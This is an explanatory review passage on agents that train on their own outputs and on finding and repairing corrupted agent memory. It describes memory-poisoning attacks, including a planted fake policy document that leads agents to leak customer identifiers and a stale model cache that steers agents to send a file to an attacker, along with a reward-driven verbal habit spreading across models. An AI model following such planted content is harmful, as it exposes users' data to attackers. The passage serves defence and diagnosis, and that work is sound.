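*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through three cycles of collecting new trajectories and training on them, with each updated model collecting the next set. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, working on ALFWorld's household tasks and on TextCraft, where an agent has to craft objects from ingredients.

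Two of the methods they tested, SDPO and OEL, use self-distillation. After each attempt, a copy of the model, called the teacher, gets a summary of the experience. The student gets only the ordinary prompt and learns to match the teacher's predictions. At the end of the cycle, the student becomes the next teacher. The researchers compared these methods with rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on successful attempts. The table shows success rates in per cent for the larger model. The ALFWorld figures are for familiar types of task in rooms not used in training.

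| Method | ALFWorld, unseen rooms: start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | TextCraft: start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | 57.0 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 58.7 |
| SDPO | 57.0 | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 62.3 | 51.0 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 57.0 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| OEL | 57.0 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 51.3 |
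| OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 | 64.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 73.7 |

OEL finished below its first-cycle result in all six settings (both models on three sets of tasks) and below the untrained model in four. SDPO fell below its first-cycle result in five settings and below the untrained model in three. Rejection fine-tuning usually made little difference. After one cycle, OEL had gained almost ten points on the ALFWorld tasks, so a developer who tested it then might have left the loop running.

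The teacher seems to be part of the problem. When Jin and colleagues tested the smaller model on the same tasks and summaries after each cycle, it used the summaries less and less successfully. The student had practised acting without them, which apparently weakened the skill it needed as the next teacher. Unlike the fixed verifier in the theory, the teacher here got worse along with the student.

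ReSAIL, the researchers' remedy, has two main parts. It trains mostly on steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions a lot, and it penalises the student for drifting from the teacher when both have the summary. Tests with the smaller model, using OEL on ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, separate the two:

- Plain OEL went from 54.9% after the first cycle to 47.4% after the third.
- Selecting informative steps raised the first figure to 66.4%, but success then fell to 50.5%.
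- The penalty for drifting started lower, at 52.9%, and rose to 64.3%.
- The full method rose from 62.2% to 74.2%.

Better data selection greatly improved the first round's results but did not prevent the later decline. Preserving the teacher's abilities helped more in the long run. The evidence is limited to small models and three cycles, and the reported spread reflects repeated tests of the trained models, not repeated training runs. But the falls of 20 points or more are far larger than that spread.

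Another precaution is to start each round from the same original model, so that errors cannot build up in the weights. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), Meng, Du and colleagues asked four coding agents to design training data for a separate model, which restarted from the same weights at every attempt. In 14 of 24 cases, the agent later beat the score of its first valid attempt. Of the searches that continued after their best result, some ended by matching it, but 78% ended with a worse one. Such declines waste effort but do no lasting damage if the developer keeps the best version.

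### Can a model improve without outside data?

Sick and colleagues report that models can improve by training on questions they wrote themselves. Given only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra", their models wrote questions, filtered them for agreement, and trained on them by self-distillation. The small model Gemma 4 E2B gained 10.2 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Their method has two safeguards that plain self-training lacks. It discards questions that the student (the model being trained) already answers correctly every time, and its teacher is a slowly changing average of the student's past versions, so one bad batch has little influence.

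This seems to conflict with *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), which argues that a closed loop cannot add information on its own. Both can be true if training helps a model more reliably apply knowledge it already has. Such training would not tell the support agent that the shop had lowered its refund limit in June. Sick and colleagues also tested question answering, where a model can check itself by answering again. They did not test agents whose actions change the world.

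The form of the self-written data also matters. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) studied models that learn from a passage by writing their own training text about it. When the models were told to rewrite the passage, their texts grew shorter over repeated rounds and performance declined. When they were told to write the passage's implications, the texts grew longer and performance stayed stable. One suggested remedy is to include the original passage in the training data, the same idea as keeping the real values in the normal distribution.

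### A verbal habit in production

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a quirk spread through several released models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. With GPT-5.4, the company traced many of these mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

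The cause was a reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage the playful style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, the reward was higher for those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Developers had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet the words became more common at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality.

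OpenAI describes how reused outputs could then strengthen the habit. The reward makes creature words more common in the model's answers, developers use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns to produce the words even more readily. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. But it has not published a comparison with a model trained without those examples, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from reused text and how much from the reward itself. The case is good evidence that a rewarded habit can spread beyond its original setting, but weaker evidence that training on reused outputs strengthens it.

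It also shows how long a correction can take. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 used creature words more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against these words to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex. For future training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples containing these words.

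Such a filter works because the habit, unlike an agent's false claim to have run a test, has an obvious marker. Even so, most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

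## How can corrupted memory be found and repaired?

Most corrupted memories have no marker as obvious as the word "goblin". The shop may notice only that its support agent is making more mistakes, which could come from a new model version, a bad memory entry or an attack. Retraining the model would leave a false refund rule in memory, and clearing the memory would not fix a worse model version.

### Why a memory fault can look like a model fault

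Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied a team of three agents that prepares business reports. One agent retrieves company policies from a shared store, another summarises them, and the third writes the report. The researchers planted a document in the store that looked like a compliance policy. It led the agents to include identifiers, such as customer numbers, that privacy rules forbid in these reports. A company that blamed the model might retrain it and still see the problem return the next time the agents retrieved the document.

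The researchers argue that an audit of the model and its session logs cannot show whether corrupted memory or bad training caused a failure, because a badly trained model with a clean memory could produce the same logs. This holds only if the auditor never changes the memory. In their experiment with gpt-oss-20b, the share of outputs containing a forbidden identifier was 69 percentage points higher when the document was in the memory store.

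The paper also reports tests of three attribution methods. One attributed all 64 failures to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. All three came from research on finding which agent and step caused a failed run, not on whether the model or the memory was at fault. The logs often contained a strong clue, since the model's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority in 59 of 65 cases.

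### Comparing runs with different memories

The simplest check is to run the same test tasks with the current memory, with no memory, and with only the stored trajectories. The tasks need known answers and must not have contributed to the memory. The model and harness stay the same in all three runs. In the table, "high" and "low" are relative to the agent's earlier success rate.

| Current memory | No memory | Trajectories only | Where to look first |
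|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The lessons |
| Low | High | Low | The trajectories, or how the harness retrieves them |
| Low | Low | High | Useful details that the lessons have lost |
| Low | Low | Low | The model, the tools or the tasks |

The case in the last row needs another test, because the agent may have depended on good entries that have since disappeared. If an older copy of the memory restores the success rate, the problem is in the memory. If the previous model version does well with the current memory, the new model is the more likely cause.

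With 100 tasks and a success rate near 70%, two independent runs can differ by about 13 percentage points through chance alone, so the shop should repeat each run before drawing conclusions from a small difference. An average success rate can also hide a serious fault. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories rarely affect unrelated requests, so a test set with few refund cases could miss a false refund rule. The comparison also cannot show whether an attacker or the agent wrote a bad entry, since both kinds of entry lower the success rate in the same way.

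### Removing one entry at a time

Ahad and colleagues also developed a test for finding the entry responsible:

1. Repeat the failed task several times and check that the harm occurs in most runs.
2. Rank the memory entries by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the top entry, repeat the task, and see whether the harm stops.
4. If it does not, restore that entry and try the next one.

The test found the planted entry in 21 of 24 attack scenarios where the harm recurred. It raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 20%. The scenarios used only eight planted entries, and the agents ran on fairly small open models.

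All three misses involved gpt-oss-20b and medical records. The model kept including patient identifiers after the researchers removed the planted document, apparently because medical vocabulary in earlier outputs was enough to trigger the behavior.

The test can also fail if two entries cause the same harm. Suppose the support agent's memory contains both the $500 rule and a lesson derived from it, "process large refunds directly". If the shop removes only one, the other still causes bad refunds. Testing every combination of entries soon becomes impractical, but a record of which entries came from which would let the shop remove related entries together. Even removing one entry at a time is slow. If the bad entry is tenth in the ranking and each check takes five runs, the test needs 55 runs.

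### Finding the failing step in an ordinary log

An investigator may instead start from the log of a failed run and look for the step that caused the failure. The benchmark Who&When tests this on 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, experts marked the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, but they judged this from the logs without rerunning the tasks.

The best of the first three methods, published in 2025, found the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Shah and Kathrotia cite this figure as evidence that ordinary logs are inadequate. Current models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them by asking directly which step was at fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao,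 Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, which traces how information passes from step to step, then has a model judge whether correcting each of up to four suspect steps would have prevented the failure. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method found the right step.

| Method | Short logs (about 9 steps) | Long logs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
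| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 50.0 | 32.8 |

The best methods therefore still miss about half of the faulty steps in short logs and more than 60% in long ones. Small differences between methods are not meaningful because the test set appears to be small. The percentages for the models asked directly are consistent with 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. Identifying the responsible agent is easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so correctly in 82.1% of the long logs.

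Some models' internal activations may contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B. It identified the faulty step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with at most 14.3% when they asked the model. However, the classifier learned from labelled logs, so its accuracy may partly come from learning where mistakes tend to occur in this benchmark.

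Better diagnosis can also improve what an agent learns. *DeFA* (2026) describes another method that traces dependencies between steps. When an agent used DeFA's diagnoses to write skills for spreadsheet tasks, accuracy was 9.0 percentage points higher on average than with the same learning method without them.

### What to record at each transfer

These methods have to infer which earlier information influenced a step. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping an audit record of every transfer, which would capture those links as they arise. Each record would include the transfer's input, output and source, along with the checks the harness ran, and a hash chain would connect the records.

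| Transfer | What the harness records | Checks without a model | Checks that need a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Source, trust level, content fingerprint and the tool call that produced it | Whether the labels stay with the content | – |
| Compaction | Identifiers and user instructions kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript | Whether order numbers and other identifiers survive | Whether a reworded instruction still holds |
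| Memory write | Source passages, writer and the result of any test | Whether the harness may store content from this source | What the entry may authorise |
| Consolidation | The passages behind a new lesson, and any entries it replaces | Whether any source entry is revoked | What the lesson may authorise |
| Action | The tool call, the information behind it and the approval | Whether the approval covers the action and is still unused | Predicted effects, if the harness simulates the action first |
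| Rollback | Saved versions of the environment, transcript and memory, the matching model cache, and effects that have already occurred | Whether all the versions match | – |

Most of these checks compare identifiers or labels, so they are fast and persuasive text in a hostile document cannot change their results. A model that checks instructions or assigns authority labels has to read the content, so hidden text could mislead it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping a separate list of instructions, like the one Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested, but making it before the agent reads any outside material. If a model then finds that an instruction is missing from a summary, a fixed rule can reject the summary.

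To explain a bad refund, an auditor would start at the payment and work backwards. The action record shows which memory entry was in the prompt, the write record shows which passage the entry came from, and the observation record identifies the document and its sender.

There is no general way to check whether a new memory entry is true. Code can sometimes be tested, but a note about a customer or a company policy usually cannot.

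### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with a planted fault. There were 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault:

- hostile text with a false source label
- a user instruction lost in compaction
- a memory that gained authority in consolidation
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old state in the model's cache
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions

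The transfer records were compared with a trace of the agent's activity in the widely used OpenTelemetry format, and with a log that contained only tool calls. The figures are percentages.

| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity trace | 23.3 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| Tool calls only | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Transfer records, no model checks | 91.7 | 0 | 91.7 |
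| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3 | 0 | 98.3 |

The model-free checks missed only reworded instructions that had lost part of their meaning. Links between sources and later content contributed most to finding the faulty step. When these links were removed from the full system, it found the step in 48.3% of cases. The model-free checks typically took less than 0.1 milliseconds, and each record averaged 524 bytes.

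These results show that the records contain enough information to find the planted faults, but not how often the system would explain a real failure. The researchers chose faults that their records were designed to expose, while the ordinary logs lacked some of the fields needed to find them. The 98.3% therefore can't be compared with the results on Who&When, where nobody planted the failures.

If an agent misreads the refund handbook, the error would pass most of these checks because the handbook is a trusted source, the agent did read it, and the shop has not revoked it. The records would still link the false $500 limit to the passage that gives $50, so a person could compare them. The design also assumes that the harness can be trusted, so an outside log remains useful.

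### Repairing the $500 rule

If a supervisor questions the $430 refund and finds that the handbook's limit is $50, correcting the memory entry is only part of the repair.

The shop first quarantines the rule. The harness stops adding it to prompts but keeps a copy as evidence. Consolidation also stops, because it could turn the affected trajectories into new lessons during the repair.

Next, the shop traces the rule back to the handbook passage and concludes that the agent misread it. If the source had been a customer's letter, the shop would check everything else from that customer too. The shop also traces the rule forward to every run that had the rule in its prompt, every lesson drawn from those runs, and every later run that used those lessons. It continues until it finds nothing new.

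| Item found | Connection to the false rule | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunds up to $500 need no approval" | The original error | Replace it with the $50 limit and a link to the handbook |
| Trajectory of the $430 refund | The rule caused the payment | Keep it as a record, mark it as a breach, and exclude it from future examples and lessons |
| Trajectory of a $35 refund | The rule was in the prompt, but the payment was allowed | Correct the reason for the payment before reusing it |
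| "Process large refunds directly" | A lesson based on the $430 refund | Revoke it |
| "Confirm the order number before paying" | A lesson based on the $430 refund and 12 unaffected runs | Write it again from the 12 unaffected runs |

The $35 refund and the last lesson show why the shop shouldn't delete everything connected to the rule. A link shows that the rule could have influenced an item, but not that it did any harm.

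Finally, the shop retests the agent with refund requests for $30, $60 and $430. The agent should pay the first and ask for approval for the other two. The shop should also give the agent ordinary tasks to check whether the repair removed anything useful. It should then run consolidation again and repeat the test, in case a trajectory it missed produces the same false lesson.

Comparing the agent with one that never had the false rule is even better. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes After-DeleteBench, which compares memories that once held deleted information with memories that never did. The benchmark measures whether the agent can reconstruct the deleted information, store it again or recall it in a later session.

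### How often does selective repair work?

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could remove a planted memory without losing good ones. It ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. The agent then received the same neutrally worded clean-up request in every case, so it had to work out which entry was bad.

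Repair succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases, meaning that the bad content was gone or harmless and every required good memory remained. Success rates varied widely with the memory system and differed by up to 41.3 percentage points from those of the harness's built-in memory. The judging model agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

Source labels can make repair easier. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, reports a test of seven repair methods on a store with 30 poisoned entries. The score combined the share of bad entries removed (ER), the share of useful memory kept (UR) and resistance to the bad content returning (RR):

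score = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

Doing nothing and deleting the whole memory both score zero. The best method deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. It failed when an otherwise correct memory from a trusted source contained a harmful instruction. None of the other automatic methods could remove such an instruction without destroying the useful fact. *memorywire* sends these entries to a person. Deleting by source would also have missed the false refund rule, because the agent had correctly labelled the handbook as its source.

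Repair also needs links between entries. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each memory, how it arrived, how trusted the agent was at the time, and every later change. This is enough to isolate everything one agent wrote. To find new lessons derived from a false rule, the harness must also record which entries and trajectories each lesson came from.

Consolidation can drop the links between data and memories, just as it drops a claim's limits in authority collapse. Even partial losses matter, since one system that Shah and Kathrotia cite needed a record of 75–90% of these links to block leaks of sensitive data.

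### Rolling back the whole memory

A rollback returns the memory to an earlier state, so there is no need to trace every entry derived from a bad one. In *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the system saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every write. A user can describe the version they want in ordinary language, and a search over descriptions of the changes finds the best match. The agent then reads only from that version.

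Su and colleagues tested ChronoMem on long conversations in which facts changed. After a rollback, the agent had to answer questions and summarise events as if the later updates had never happened. ChronoMem did this substantially better than methods that relied only on prompts or retrieval.

If the shop restored the memory from 2 March, the day before the agent misread the handbook, it would lose the false rule and all the lessons that came from it, but also every correct lesson since then. Google's Vertex AI can restore an earlier version of a single memory, which keeps all the other entries, including any that came from the false rule. The shop could instead restore the old snapshot and add back the unaffected entries, but it would need the links between entries to identify them.

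### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the memory or transcript does not necessarily reset the model's cache. When a model reads a prompt, its server can save some of the intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid processing the same text again. If an application deletes part of a conversation but keeps using the old cache, the deleted text can still influence the model.

In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this with agents that had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient. An earlier, rejected branch of the conversation named an attacker's address. The application removed that branch from its transcript, then sent the model the same next message with either the old cache or one rebuilt from the cleaned transcript, so only the cache differed.

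The agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. When the researchers replaced the attacker's address in the cached text with neutral words of the same length, all 25 failures disappeared, which is strong evidence that the deleted address caused them.

The 25 failures came from four of the seven models. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each failed in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one. The overall failure rate of 40% therefore depends on which models were tested and is not an estimate of the risk for a typical agent.

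Zhang and Yang tested the standard rollback function in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. They confirmed that it had removed the rejected branch from the saved conversation, but the old cache still caused failures in 25 of 45 cases across five models. Telling the models to distrust rejected content reduced the failures to 14. Rebuilding the cache prevented all of them, as did cutting it back to the last approved message or restoring an earlier copy.

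The problem arises when an application keeps using a session's old cache after a rollback. Servers such as vLLM avoid this because they reuse a cache only when its text matches the new request. Zhang and Yang did not determine how commercial providers handle their hidden caches. After repairing the refund rule, the shop should restart any open sessions that have read it, since the rule may remain in their prompts as well as their caches.

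Repairing the agent's memory can't undo the $430 payment. The shop can accept the loss or ask the customer to return the money, but either is a new decision. Memory repair also can't unsend an email, and a model already trained on the affected trajectories may keep the habit it learned from them. The agent's history should show both the payment and the correction, because Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents did worse when their history omitted a mistake whose effects remained.

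### Proposals for governed memory

Lam and colleagues propose SSGM, a framework for controlling memory changes before they take effect. It lets the agent suggest a change but leaves acceptance to the system. Before consolidation, the system would check new content against trusted facts, remove entries that are too old, and limit who can read or change each memory.

For the refund rule, this could work well if the system checked every change against the handbook, but it could make matters worse if the system treated the agent's first entry as the trusted fact. The false $500 limit would then block the correct $50 limit when the agent later read the handbook properly. Lam and colleagues recognise the general conflict between keeping memory stable and letting it change, but their framework is conceptual and they support it with formal analysis.

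The table compares SSGM with the other proposals by the evidence for each.

| Proposal | How researchers tested it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SSGM | Formal analysis | Effect on working agents |
| Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records | 240 constructed runs | Natural failures and mistaken readings of trusted sources |
| Ahad and colleagues' removal test | 25 attack scenarios and 14 harmless ones | Several entries with the same effect |
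| *memorywire*'s deletion by source | A store with 30 poisoned entries | False entries from trusted sources |
| ChronoMem | Long conversations with rollback tasks | Good entries written after the restored version, and effects outside memory |

The removal test and deletion by source have the most direct evidence for finding or removing harmful entries, but both depend on conditions the shop may not meet. Transfer records would help with both, since they show which entries belong together and where they came from.

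Research on recovery is sparse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent agents, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back changes. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. *MemSecBench* and *memorywire* provide some of the first success rates, but both used memories that researchers had deliberately poisoned. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a repair should also cover summaries, skills and anything else derived from the corrupted memory, and that a separate check should confirm their deletion. The shop would need that check even after a successful rollback, because a lesson copied into another agent's memory could bring back the $500 rule.
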